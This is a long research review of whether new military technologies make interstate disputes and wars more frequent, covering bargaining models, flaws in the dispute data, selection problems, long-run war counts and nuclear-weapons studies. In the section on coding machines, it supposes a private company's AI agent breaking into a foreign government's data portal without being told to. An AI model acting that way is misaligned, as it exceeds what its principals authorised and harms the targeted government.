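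In their result for two equally matched states, a higher cost of conflict makes conflict more likely up to a point, and beyond that point only deters it. Let k be the cost of conflict, as a share of the value of the whole territory, and let m be the amount that moving first adds to a state's chance of winning. A state that has to respond to a challenge expects ½ − m − k from fighting, so it will concede until it is left with terms worth that much. If m = 0.1, it holds out for terms worth 0.3 when conflict costs 0.1, but only 0.1 when conflict costs 0.3. Once the cost reaches 0.4, it will concede everything. Until then, a higher cost lets a challenger gain more from the other side's fear of conflict. Above 0.4, the challenger has nothing more to gain from that fear.

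A weapon that reduces the losses from fighting could make conflict less likely if those losses were already fairly low, and more likely if they were so high that states were avoiding fighting. Baliga and Sjöström connect this pattern to the stability-instability paradox, the claim that smaller conflicts become more likely when nuclear war is safely deterred. The result depends on challengers being unable to back down. If they could withdraw without losing much, their targets would have less reason to give way.

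### Advantages that end in deals

A powerful weapon might change world politics without changing the number of disputes. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, argue that this is one reason researchers have found so little systematic evidence linking technology to war. Technology changes what states can do to one another, but governments anticipate the result and adjust their agreements. The stronger state demands more and the weaker state concedes it, so neither needs to use force.

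In the earlier example, a new weapon raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. Both governments know this, so A gains a fifth of the territory without a dispute, and a table of disputes shows zero for that pair of states in that year.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke argue that a military advantage should usually lead to concessions if everyone can see it and nobody can easily undo it. Their main example is reconnaissance satellites, since a target generally knows that they are overhead and can do little about them. A secret advantage is more likely to lead to an attack. A state whose spies find a gap in an enemy's defences cannot use it as a threat, because the enemy would then close the gap, so the state is tempted to exploit it in a surprise attack.

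This makes a finding of "no effect on disputes" hard to interpret. The weapon may be unimportant, or it may be so important that states have already adjusted to it. Researchers could also use this argument to explain away any failure to find an effect, so testing it would require separate evidence, such as new borders, trade terms or basing rights, that agreements changed after the weapon arrived.

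Even perfect data on agreements would not let researchers predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, technology can make war more or less likely, but much of the variation between cases will remain random.

### More wars, but shorter ones

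The number of conflicts also does not fully measure the harm they do. Bressler and colleagues model two states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They find that the states' welfare first falls and then rises as the advantage shifts from defenders to attackers.

States do best when defenders have a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, each state must spend more to deter the other. States do worst when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage, because that is when extra arms most improve a state's chance of victory. Peace is then expensive, and any war is large and long. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but short, and the winner can stop paying for arms afterward because its only rival is gone.

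In the model, as in the usual prediction, a greater offensive advantage makes war more frequent. The model is little help in predicting minor disputes because its states either attack or stay at peace. Bressler and colleagues urge caution because governments have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Austria-Hungary in 1914, Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 all expected quick victories and got long wars. A technology that only appears to favour attackers could make wars as frequent as if attackers had a large advantage, but as long as if neither side had one.

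### What each mechanism predicts

Some of these mechanisms could increase the number of disputes and others could reduce it, and a single weapon can involve several at once. Drones, for example, may be cheap to use, uncertain in their performance and unequally distributed among states.

| Change brought by the technology | Effect on the onset of disputes | Effect on escalation |
|---|---|---|
| War becomes cheaper for one side, and both know it | Perhaps a few more while states revise their agreements | Little by itself; more if the costs of war are uncertain |
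| Nobody is sure how well a weapon works | More, especially soon after it appears | More likely |
| Power is about to shift far and fast | More before the shift, started by the declining state | More likely, up to war |
| Attacking becomes easier for every state | More, including sudden seizures of territory | More likely, unless leaders fear total defeat |
| Striking first brings a large advantage | Little direct effect | More likely and faster |
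| Small uses of force become cheap | More, mostly minor | A smaller share escalate |
| Conflict becomes costlier for both sides | More up to a turning point, then fewer | Clashes follow the same pattern |
| One state gains a visible, lasting lead | Little change, because the other side makes concessions | Little change |
| Attackers gain an overwhelming advantage | More attacks; no clear prediction for minor disputes | War more likely, but shorter |

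## What the dispute data record and what they miss

Testing these predictions requires records of disputes and records of which states had the technology. Both have gaps, and some of these gaps can make disputes appear to rise or fall when they did not.

### A list that stops in 2014

COW's current list of disputes, version 5.0, and Gibler and Miller's replacement for it both end in 2014. Neither includes the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan or Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most of the spread of armed drones came after 2014, as did all of today's military AI.

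The political scientist Vito D'Orazio leads a three-year project to add the years up to 2024 in a sixth version, according to West Virginia University's June 2024 announcement, *WVU research reveals patterns behind armed conflicts, bolstering national security*. The project also includes MID Live, a feed meant to detect incidents in near real time and post possible disputes on the social network X. In June 2026 the news page of the Correlates of War Project listed new versions of its data on national capabilities and arms technology, but neither the sixth version nor MID Live. Version 5.0 was still the current list in August 2026. Until the sixth version is released, researchers can use COW's list to study only the early years of armed drones, and they cannot use it to study current military AI.

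### Errors in the list

For *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years trying to trace each dispute in the historical record. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, over a tenth of the list, and making major changes to 234 others and minor changes to 1,009. A later version by Gibler and colleagues drops 373 disputes and changes more than 72 percent of the Correlates of War (COW) data.

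Gibler and colleagues reran earlier studies on the corrected list. Findings about the onset of disputes held up, but some findings about escalation, duration and reciprocation (whether the target responds with military action) reversed.

The difference probably comes from how the two kinds of study use the list. A duplicate entry doesn't change an onset study's data if the pair of states is already coded as having a dispute that year. An escalation study leaves out the peaceful years, so it has far fewer cases and a wrong date or hostility level matters more. The older work linking arms races to escalation, including Diehl's and Sample's, predates the audit. Researchers should therefore check any new finding that a weapon makes disputes more or less likely to escalate against both lists. Findings about onset are less likely to depend on which list is used.

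### Protests and deaths

The coding rules create a second problem. COW generally leaves out actions by a state's forces against foreign private citizens, except for seizures in disputed territory, attacks on international shipping, and the pursuit of rebels across a border. Even these count only if the other government protests or responds militarily. Gibler and Miller call a case "protest-dependent" if that government only protested. Their file includes Romania's seizure of a German train in 1914 and Sudan's seizure of an Egyptian university in 1993.

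Two identical seizures can be recorded differently because one government sent a diplomatic note and the other did not. A single episode can also add many disputes. In *MID Data*, Gibler identifies 84 disputes, almost 4 percent of the total, as attacks on shipping during the "Tanker War" between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. Someone looking for the effect of anti-ship missiles could easily mistake that cluster for a general rise in disputes between states.

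Many researchers try to remove protest-dependent cases by keeping only disputes in which someone died. This filter does remove them, because their targets are private citizens and the data record no deaths among the target state's forces. But it also removes most of the cases researchers want to keep. In Gibler and Miller's data, it cuts 2,202 confrontations to 532, and the Cuban Missile Crisis is among those removed.

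Limiting the data to fatal disputes also distorts results. Gibler and Little found in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001* that studies that do this underestimate how much a shared border raises the risk of conflict and how much similar governments reduce it. They recommend removing the protest-dependent cases instead.

Counting only fatal disputes is even more misleading for drones. Suppose two rivals each shoot down one of the other's reconnaissance aircraft every year, and the crew dies in half of the cases. If both switch to drones, the count of fatal disputes will fall to zero even if they keep shooting down each other's aircraft at the same rate.

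### When machines replace crews

COW's definition covers force against another state's property as well as its armed forces, and it does not mention crews, so shooting down a government's drone can qualify just as shooting down a piloted aircraft can. West Virginia University cites North Korea's downing of an American helicopter in December 1994 as an example of a dispute that stayed short of war. A drone would have been the same kind of target, but it would have had no crew to kill or capture.

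Even so, a rule that stays the same can give a different count when machines take over a job:

- **An apparent rise.** A soldier who watches a foreign border post from a hill on his own side creates no incident. If a small drone crosses the border by 200 metres to do the same job, it commits a border violation, which is level 3 on the hostility scale.
- **An apparent fall.** A captured pilot is strong evidence of who sent an aircraft. A government can more easily deny owning an unmarked drone, and if nobody can show that a state sent it, coders have no explicit act to record.

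Accidents are harder to classify. A drone that strays across a border after losing its navigation signal should not count, because no government ordered it across. But coders know only what governments and witnesses report, and a government can describe its own deliberate incursion as a malfunction or accuse a rival of attacking when the rival's drone malfunctioned.

Autonomous weapons make it even harder to distinguish authorized acts from accidents. A government may approve the use of a weapon that selects its own targets but not approve, or even foresee, a particular shot. If coders treat that shot as an accident and the other state deliberately fires back, the return fire is the first explicit act in the record, and a directed data set would list the state that was fired on as the initiator.

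Cyber operations fit the definition poorly for two reasons. The hostility scale consists mostly of physical acts, such as blockades, seizures and clashes, and threats of them, and copying a file resembles none of these. An operation that wrecked a power station would look more like an attack, but the government behind it would probably hide its role, so the operation would not be explicit, as the definition requires.

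An AI system could intrude far into a foreign state's affairs without creating a dispute. In one hypothetical case, an AI agent belonging to a private American company breaks into an Australian government data portal without being told to, and Australia's prime minister protests in public.

The breach targeted a government, but it does not count as a militarized dispute because the agent belongs to a private company and no state ordered it to use military force. The prime minister's protest does not change this, because the protest rule covers a state's forces acting against private citizens, not a private company's system acting against a state. If Australia responded by threatening the United States with force, that threat would start a dispute, but the breach would be its cause and not part of it. A rise in such breaches could therefore worsen relations between governments for years without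 changing the number of disputes.

Other data sets do not fill the gap. ACLED (2026), which records political violence event by event, puts air-to-ground attacks by drones and by crewed aircraft in the same category. It uses that category only when a strike happens without other fighting, so a strike during a gun battle may appear in a different category.

*Unmanned Aerial Systems Military Incidents* (Johnson and Schaus, 2022) lists drone incidents separately, but it covers only certain types of drone and was last updated in September 2022. Researchers also can't use the list alone to tell whether drone flights lead to incidents more often than crewed flights, because they would need to know how many flights of each kind took place and how many led to an incident.

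### Which incidents get reported

Coders can include only recorded incidents that they manage to find. Wars leave plenty of evidence, but a brief alert on a remote border may leave none. The Correlates of War Project has systematic records of individual incidents only from 1993 onwards. For the sixth version of its dispute data, students and Air Force cadets are to search a wide range of international news sources.

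Better reporting raises measured onset and lowers measured escalation. Suppose that two periods each have 200 minor disputes and 10 wars, and that coders find every war but only 40 percent of the minor disputes in the first period and 80 percent in the second. Recorded disputes would rise from 90 to 170, and the share of them that are wars would fall from 11 percent to 6 percent.

| | First period | Second period |
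|---|---|---|
| Minor disputes that happened | 200 | 200 |
| Minor disputes in the data | 80 | 160 |
| Wars in the data | 10 | 10 |
| All disputes in the data | 90 | 170 |
| Share that became wars | 11% | 6% |

The change in reporting alone makes disputes appear almost twice as common in the data and about half as likely to end in war. Section 3's reasoning about drones predicts the same pattern, so finding it in the data would not be enough to confirm the theory.

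Drones may themselves improve reporting, since many carry cameras and their wreckage can be photographed and shared. Changes in how researchers collect the data could also lead to more incidents being recorded. D'Orazio argues that early information about possible disputes is useful for forecasting even before anyone has fully checked it. But if automated detection picks up minor incidents that earlier coders would have missed, the count of disputes could jump just as armed forces adopt AI. Researchers could measure the jump by running the new method on a few years already coded by hand.

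### Measuring the technology

The simplest measure of a technology records only whether a state has it, so a state with three armed drones gets the same score as a state with three thousand.

*A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) extends this approach to 29 weapons in seven categories, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. For each state and year, it codes a weapon as 0 if it is not yet in use, 1 if it is in use, and 9 if it has been superseded by a better one of the same kind. France, for example, has a 0 for breech-loading artillery until 1877, when it adopted its first effective model, then a 1 until 1898, when a gun with a recoil mechanism superseded it, and a 9 from then on.

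They also add up the weapons to give each state an overall level of technology:

Iᵢₜ = Σⱼ dᵢⱼₜ

Here dᵢⱼₜ is 1 if state i in year t uses weapon j or a more advanced weapon in the same category, and 0 otherwise. The index gives every step equal weight, so a state's first armed drone adds as much to the index as a move from one generation of tanks to the next.

The index reflects military strength to some extent. In 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, the side that started the war won 89 percent of the time if it had the more advanced weapons and 50 percent if it had the less advanced ones. The sample contains no years of peace, so this result is not evidence that better weapons cause wars. The difference in win rates may also partly reflect states choosing to fight wars they expected to win.

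Hariri and Wingender do not record how many of each weapon a state has. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because once armies start replacing an old weapon, they usually finish quickly. Russia adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had made two million within five years. The argument is weaker for large drones, which an air force may buy in small numbers and fly alongside crewed aircraft for decades.

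Their definition of a weapon also limits what the data can show about AI. They include only equipment designed to kill, which rules out radar, and they leave out naval weapons, missile defences and ballistic missiles. Software that analyses satellite images or recommends targets would not appear in the data. Armed drones are a single entry, whether a pilot on the ground steers them or they find their own targets.

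The political scientist Mark Souva measures military power by the weapons that states hold instead of by population and steel output. His measure is closer to what an army can do than COW's capability index is, and it suits questions about the balance of power between two states. To study the effect of one technology, a researcher still needs separate data on that technology, because the total can rise for many reasons. Software is also a problem for any measure based on weapons holdings, since an update can change what a weapon does without changing the number of weapons.

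### Who gets the weapon

Even perfect records of disputes and weapons would not solve the selection problem, because states that acquire a weapon may already differ from those that do not. Hariri and Wingender provide some evidence of these differences by measuring how many years each state took to adopt a weapon after its first use anywhere. States that were at war during a weapon's first ten years adopted it 4.7 years sooner than others, and states with a neighbour that adopted it in that period did so 7 years sooner. After controlling for wealth, democracy, material capabilities and each state's permanent features, they found differences of 2.5 and 3.2 years, respectively.

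Hariri and Wingender conclude that war and better-armed neighbours drive adoption, but their evidence is clearer for neighbours than for war. Their war variable covers the full ten years, so it counts a war in the eighth year even if the state adopted the weapon in the second. Some of the association could therefore reflect weapons leading to war.

An invented example shows how selection can distort a comparison. It involves 200 pairs of states and a weapon that has no effect on disputes. Half the pairs are hostile, with a 20 percent chance of a new dispute each year, and half are calm, with a 2 percent chance. Hostile pairs are more likely to acquire the weapon.

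| | Hostile pairs | Calm pairs | Expected disputes a year | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the weapon | 60 | 10 | 12.2 | 17.4% |
| Without it | 40 | 90 | 9.8 | 7.5% |

Pairs of states with the weapon have more than twice the risk of a dispute that other pairs have, even though the weapon doesn't affect that risk. Researchers have three main ways to correct for this.

**Pair fixed effects** replace the single constant b₀ in the standard model with a separate constant for each pair. The model then compares each pair with itself before and after the weapon arrives. In the example, hostile pairs have a 20 percent risk both before and after, so the false effect disappears.

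In a logistic regression, this method drops every pair of states that never has a dispute, because a very low constant for that pair can fit all its zeros. This excludes more than nine pairs in ten, including any that the weapon itself kept at peace.

Fixed effects also fail if hostility changes over time. Suppose the 20 percent risk is a ten-year average of 10 percent in the first five years and 30 percent in the last five. Governments order the weapon when relations worsen in year six, and it arrives at the start of year eight. The average risk is about 16 percent before the weapon arrives and 30 percent afterwards, so the useless weapon again appears to raise the risk.

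**Instruments** are outside influences that change who gets a weapon but affect disputes in no other way. The ideal instrument would be a lottery that a supplier used to decide which pairs of states could buy the weapon. Suppose 50 percent of the pairs drawn acquired it, compared with 30 percent of the rest. If the weapon had no effect, both groups would have the same rate of disputes. If the rate were 1 percentage point higher among the pairs drawn, dividing that by the 20-point difference in acquisition (0.01 / 0.20) would give an estimated effect of 5 percentage points for the pairs that acquired the weapon because of the draw.

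Suppliers do not distribute weapons at random, and good substitutes for random assignment are rare. The breech-loading rifle spread quickly after Prussia used it to defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, so many armies adopted it because of other countries' wars. But those victories also made Prussia a more powerful neighbour, which could affect disputes whether or not anyone bought the rifle. A plausible instrumental variable may also be too weak to be useful, as in Ito's failed attempt to use tariff preferences in the study of trade.

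Researchers can also check whether the risk of a dispute rose before or after the weapon was adopted. In the ten-year example, looking at each year separately would show the risk jumping in year six, two years before the weapon arrived, which suggests that something else caused the increase. Researchers can also compare pairs that acquired the weapon earlier with pairs that acquired it later. Hariri and Wingender's data are precise enough for this in most cases, but they give only the year of adoption, so they cannot show whether a dispute that began in that year came before or after the weapon.

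A new weapon can lead to more disputes even before it arrives, because a rival that fears a coming shift in power may attack early. To check for this, a researcher would need to know when the order became public and which state acted first. Attacks by the rival soon after the announcement would suggest that the weapon caused the rise. If disputes were already increasing before anyone knew of the order, the hostility that led to the purchase would be a more likely cause.

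## Long-run counts of disputes and wars as military technology changed

Hostile states tend to acquire new weapons first, so some researchers compare periods instead of comparing states with and without a weapon. They check whether the world had more wars or disputes after a technology had spread to every major army than it had before. The longest records cover only wars, because the lists of minor disputes begin in 1816.

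### European wars since 1648

To compare periods, a researcher must first decide when attackers had the advantage. Fearon thinks it is virtually impossible to tell from the weapons alone. Nineteenth-century armies, for example, gained both mobility and firepower, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. He therefore looks at wars between evenly matched opponents. He infers that defenders had the advantage if these were long wars of attrition with few decisive battles, and that attackers did if the wars were short and settled by a few battles.

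Fearon compares 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, using the political scientist Jack Levy's data on wars involving great powers, the strongest states of their time. He leaves out the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars and everything from 1914 onwards, because the wars that began in 1792 and 1914 radically changed what observers believed about attack and defence.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
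| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Average great-power battle deaths in such a war | 152,070 | 38,620 |

By this measure, defenders had the advantage in the earlier period, and most military historians agree. New fortress designs forced invaders into slow sieges, since an army that marched past a fortress exposed its supply lines. Commanders also could not let their soldiers forage unguarded, because many would desert. Napoleon's mass armies could move faster and live off the land, and later armies had better roads and railways.

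The nineteenth century was the more peaceful of the two periods, the opposite of what we would expect if easier attack caused war. The drop in all wars involving a great power is small enough to be chance, but the drop in wars between great powers is harder to attribute to chance. At a constant rate, about 10 of the 24 wars between great powers would have fallen in the later period, and there would be only about a 1% chance of four or fewer. This calculation treats the wars as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

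Fearon's measure also has a weakness, because the length of wars depends partly on which wars rulers choose to fight. If rulers after 1815 attacked only when they expected a quick victory, wars would have become shorter even without any change in technology.

### Why decisive wars might deter rulers

Fearon's explanation is that an advantage for attackers makes war a bigger gamble. He illustrates this with two risk-averse rulers dividing a region. Each values a share x of the territory at √x, so losing his last territory would hurt him more than gaining the same amount would please him.

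- If war always ends in total victory for one side, with even odds, its value to each ruler is (√1 + √0)/2 = 0.5. A certain share of 0.25 is worth the same, because √0.25 = 0.5. Both rulers therefore prefer any split between 0.25 and 0.75 to war.
- If a third of wars end in a stalemate that leaves each side with half, the value of war rises to (√1 + √0 + √0.5)/3 = 0.57. Each ruler now holds out for 0.32, and the bargaining range shrinks to 0.32–0.68.

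Stalemates make war safer, so they narrow the range of settlements that both rulers prefer to fighting. Fearon accepts that technology that makes attack easier can also narrow this range, because faster armies may gain more from striking first and decisive wars may cost less by ending sooner. The theory alone therefore does not settle whether easier attack makes war more or less likely.

The fate of defeated rulers fits his explanation. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne after a war, either to an enemy or to a revolt at home. Later defeats often brought occupation, unrest or the fall of the government, as in France in 1871 and Russia in 1905. Fearon cites a study of 1815–1975 which found that 18.8 percent of governments that fought a war fell violently during it or within three years of its end, about twice the rate for states not at war. The figure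 was 44 percent for governments that started a war and lost it.

Major powers also began to win more of the wars they started, from slightly more than half before 1800 to about 74 percent in the nineteenth century. Fearon takes this as a sign that rulers had become choosier about which wars to start, but it could also mean that attacking had become easier.

His argument also helps explain why Britain has fought more wars since 1815 than any country except France. The usual theory predicts that Britain should have had less reason to fight than its neighbours, because the Channel made it hard to invade. Most of Britain's wars were colonial or distant ones in which no enemy army was likely to reach London. Germany, which had the most exposed borders of the great powers, fought fewer than half as many wars as Britain.

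Political change, as well as technology, made war riskier for rulers. The French Revolution undermined the divine right of kings, and monarchs increasingly had to justify a war and its results to their people. Fearon thinks this change and the new armies together made war riskier, but his figures cannot separate their effects.

### Shared borders and nuclear weapons

Fearon counts two facts in favour of the usual theory: distance makes attack harder, and states mostly fight their neighbours. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were fought by states that shared a border or were separated by less than 150 miles of water. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, which may explain some of this pattern.

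The other fact is that the major powers did not fight one another in the half-century after 1945. Nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to conquer a state that can retaliate, which is usually treated as an advantage for the defender. Two things weaken this evidence. Europe also had long periods without a major war between great powers before nuclear weapons, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914, and such wars had been growing rarer since 1495. The post-war peace also fits Fearon's own explanation, since a war that might end in nuclear destruction is an enormous gamble.

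### Van Evera's reading of the same history

Van Evera tests the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789, and concludes that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. He and Fearon agree about much of the military history but disagree about why the nineteenth century was so peaceful.

Van Evera argues that defenders regained the advantage in the decades after 1815 because conservative governments gave up the mass army, which required and encouraged popular government. Fearon replies that rulers still knew how to raise a mass army, and that the first state to do so while the others kept small armies would have had an enormous advantage in attack.

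Van Evera accepts that defenders' military advantage weakened again when mass armies returned in the mid-1800s. He attributes the rarity of war after 1871 to diplomacy. From 1879 to 1887, Bismarck built a network of defensive alliances that would have left an aggressor outnumbered. According to Fearon, nearly all of Van Evera's case for the nineteenth century depends on counting diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance, first Britain's support for the weaker side in Europe and then Bismarck's alliances. If the balance is measured by military technology alone, periods of easy conquest do not match periods of war as closely.

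By Van Evera's own account, machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railways gave defenders an enormous advantage in the First World War. He argues that leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense affect the risk of war even more than the balance itself. But European leaders believed in attack most strongly from 1890, as Fearon points out, and the great powers of Europe stayed at peace with one another for another 24 years. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and concluded that perceptions of the balance had little effect on the likelihood of war.

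Researchers who can explain a peaceful period by weapons, alliances or beliefs have more ways to make the theory fit, even though alliances and beliefs plausibly do affect decisions about war. Some of the alliances may also be responses to the weapons, since Van Evera accepts that states cooperate more closely against aggressors when attack is easy, although he thinks other effects outweigh this one.

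### Yearly counts of wars and disputes

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, tested the theory with statistics instead of case studies. They modelled the worldwide numbers of wars and of militarized disputes over time to see whether shifts in the offense-defense balance explained the changes, and whether the theory explained them better than other theories did.

They used event count models, which suit outcomes that can only be whole numbers such as 0, 1 or 2. A typical model of this kind has the form

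ln(expected number in year t) = b₀ + b₁ · balance(t) + b₂ · other conditions(t)

If b₁ were 0.7, for example, a one-unit shift in the balance would roughly double the expected number. If b₁ were zero, the balance would make no difference.

The results cast doubt on the theory but supported other explanations of conflict. This test includes disputes as well as wars, so it addresses how often disputes begin more directly than Fearon's or Van Evera's test does. But the balance is hard to measure, and random measurement error would tend to push b₁ towards zero even if the true effect were large. Yearly data also contain less information about technology than the number of years suggests. If the balance shifted only five times in 150 years, there would be 150 yearly counts but only five shifts from which to estimate the effect.

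### More states, more pairs

*The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2011) found that the number of pairs of countries in conflict rose by about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2001, or roughly thirteenfold over the whole period. The count used COW's dispute data and included any dispute that reached at least a display of force. Conflicts involving the United States made up only about a tenth of the total, and the trend was the same without them.

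The number of countries also grew, from fewer than 50 to more than 180, as empires and federations broke up. A world of n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 50 states to 190 raises the number of pairs almost fifteenfold, from 1,225 to 17,955. If every pair had a 0.3 percent chance of conflict each year, the expected number of conflicts would rise from about 4 to about 54, even though no pair had become more likely to fight. Harrison and Wolf found no long-term trend in the rate per pair, which was lower in 2001 than in the 1870s.

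The rate per pair can also mislead, because most pairs of states are too weak and too far apart to fight. In the invented example below, states have an average of six others within reach, and the risk for those pairs doubles.

| | 50 states | 190 states |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,225 | 17,955 |
| Pairs able to fight | 150 | 570 |
| Yearly risk for a pair able to fight | 2% | 4% |
| Expected conflicts a year | 3 | 22.8 |
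| Conflicts per 1,000 pairs of any kind | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The conflict rate across all pairs falls by almost half, even though each pair that could fight is now twice as likely to. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller therefore divided the number of conflicts by the number of pairs with a realistic opportunity to fight. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found that the rate at which states used force against each other did not decline steadily and fell only after the Cold War ended.

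Technology complicates this correction because it changes which pairs of states can fight. A long-range missile might allow two distant states to threaten each other for the first time. If a researcher then added that pair to the denominator, the rate of disputes might not rise, even though the missile had made new disputes possible.

Harrison and Wolf argue that researchers should not simply adjust for the number of states, because wars help to create states and new states often fight. But some of the increase may only reflect reclassification. If a country splits in two and the same groups keep fighting across the new border, what was a civil war is then counted as a conflict between states.

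### Are wars becoming more frequent?

Harrison and Wolf opened their article by claiming that wars were becoming more frequent. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, object that most of the events Harrison and Wolf counted were not wars. Of 1,553 disputes that involved a use of force, only 313 had any recorded deaths. One of the 1,553 was a three-day dispute in 1997 in which Canada seized four American fishing boats and released them after their captains paid a fine.

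Using a list of wars alone, Gleditsch and Pickering found that the number of wars rose until the later nineteenth century, fell, rose to a smaller peak around the 1960s, and then fell again. The list includes no wars between states for 2004–10. The linear trend over the whole record is downward, but not by enough to rule out chance. The lull did not last. Armenia and Azerbaijan fought a war in 2020, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. International crises, like wars, became less common towards the end of the twentieth century.

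Gleditsch and Pickering suspect that much of the rise in disputes comes from better records of minor incidents. COW's list of states may also introduce error, because before 1920 it generally left out states without diplomatic relations with Britain and France, so the data omit many conflicts outside Europe.

Harrison and Wolf (2014) replied in the same issue of the *Economic History Review*. They conceded that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more accurate than "war", but defended the upward trend. More than half of the disputes that involved a use of force drew a military response, so most were not one-sided seizures of boats. Some disputes without recorded deaths were also very serious, such as Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia. The upward trend in disputes involving at least a use of force remained when they dropped the years before 1914, for which the list of states was least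 complete.

They also argued that if old records missed minor disputes, threats and displays of force, the least serious levels, should make up a small share of the nineteenth-century data. Those levels made up a larger share in the late nineteenth century than in the 1990s. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because seizures of fishing boats count as uses of force, and early records could have missed many minor incidents at that level too.

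Both sides agree that the share of disputes that became wars fell over the twentieth century, though better reporting of minor disputes could produce the same pattern.

### Cheaper destruction

Harrison and Wolf suggest that technology helped drive the rise in conflicts. Modern weapons cost far more than old ones, but their destructive power has risen even faster, so the price of a given amount of destruction has fallen. By 1945, one aircraft with one atomic bomb could do damage that had taken fleets of bombers many missions.

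Gleditsch and Pickering reply that a state's prospects in war depend on its strength relative to its opponent's, so neither side gains an advantage if weapons become cheaper for both. They add that more destructive weapons increase the losses from war, which gives states more reason to settle. Harrison and Wolf answer that two states may respond differently to the same fall in weapon prices if one has more trade to lose. They also argue that greater destructive power can increase the advantage of striking first.

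Neither side tests these arguments directly. Harrison and Wolf's statistical models include trade, democracy and the number of states, but no measure of military technology. Their other results give only indirect hints. The richest 24 percent of countries by income per head started about 25 percent of disputes, so the countries that could most easily afford advanced weapons did not start more than their share. Countries with large economies did start more than their share, but they also had larger armed forces and more interests abroad.

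### One history

All of these studies draw on the same world history, in which major shifts in military technology were few and coincided with many other changes. Between 1789 and 1815, Europe acquired mass armies, a new basis for political legitimacy, and a peace settlement that the historian Paul Schroeder credits with resolving many of the quarrels behind earlier wars. Any of these could explain why great powers fought less often afterward. Researchers cannot observe how often those powers would have fought with mass armies but without the settlement.

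A long period without conflict is also weak evidence that anything has changed. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between consecutive conflicts in the same pair of states. Most gaps were short, but gaps of several decades were far more common than if every pair had the same constant risk of conflict. In their model, a pair can have two conflicts in two years and then none for a generation without any change in the underlying process.

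World totals can also hide a weapon's effect on the states that have it. Suppose a new missile raises the number of new disputes among pairs of states that acquire it from 2 a year to 4, while better diplomacy reduces the number among all other pairs from 30 to 28. The world total stays at 32, even though the missile has doubled the number of disputes among the states that acquired it.

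## Nuclear weapons and disputes

Researchers can also compare pairs of states with and without a particular weapon, and they have studied nuclear weapons the most. Using much the same data, they have variously concluded that nuclear weapons nearly eliminate war between the states that own them, make little difference, embolden those states, and protect them from attack. Their conclusions differ even though only ten states have built nuclear weapons, historians know roughly when each did, and the weapons are so powerful that they should affect the number of disputes if any weapon does.

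Most of these studies sort pairs of states into three groups: nuclear pairs (both states have nuclear weapons), mixed pairs (only one does), and non-nuclear pairs (neither does).

### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance makes lower levels of conflict less stable, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither will start a nuclear war, so both have less to fear from a border clash. Supporters of the idea agree that minor disputes should become more common between nuclear-armed rivals, but disagree about whether conventional wars should too.

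Rauchhaus (2009, *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*) tested the stability-instability paradox on all pairs of states, measuring wars separately from less serious conflict. Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons had far lower odds of war than other pairs but took more risks in low-level disputes, as the paradox predicts. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more disputes and more wars.

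### A 2.7-million-fold effect

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) reproduced Rauchhaus's results using the original data and code. Those results implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Bell and Miller traced this figure to a computational error.

No data on nuclear weapons could support an effect that large, which corresponds to a logistic regression coefficient of about −14.8 (e to the power 14.8 is roughly 2.7 million). *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) counts only 1,115 dyad-years among nuclear pairs from 1954 to 2010. With a true risk of war of 0.27 percent a year, a sample of that size would still have a 5 percent chance of containing no wars. So even if none of those dyad-years had contained a war, and similar pairs without the weapons had a risk of 1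 percent a year, the data could establish only about a fourfold reduction.

Logistic regression handles groups with few or no wars badly. If a group contains no wars, the model's fit keeps improving as the group's coefficient falls towards minus infinity, and the software may stop at an arbitrary large negative number. Pairs of nuclear-armed states have had one war or none, depending on how a researcher dates the Kargil War and Pakistan's first usable weapon.

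Using what they considered more suitable methods, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the likelihood of war between pairs of nuclear-armed states and other pairs. With so few cases, even a strong deterrent effect could go undetected, so this result does not show that nuclear weapons fail to deter war. But the statistics add little to the theoretical argument for deterrence. Nuclear-armed states also have other reasons not to fight each other. Most are far apart, and a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive.

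The rise in low-level disputes also disappeared once Bell and Miller accounted for how much each pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought several wars.

### Shields and wider interests

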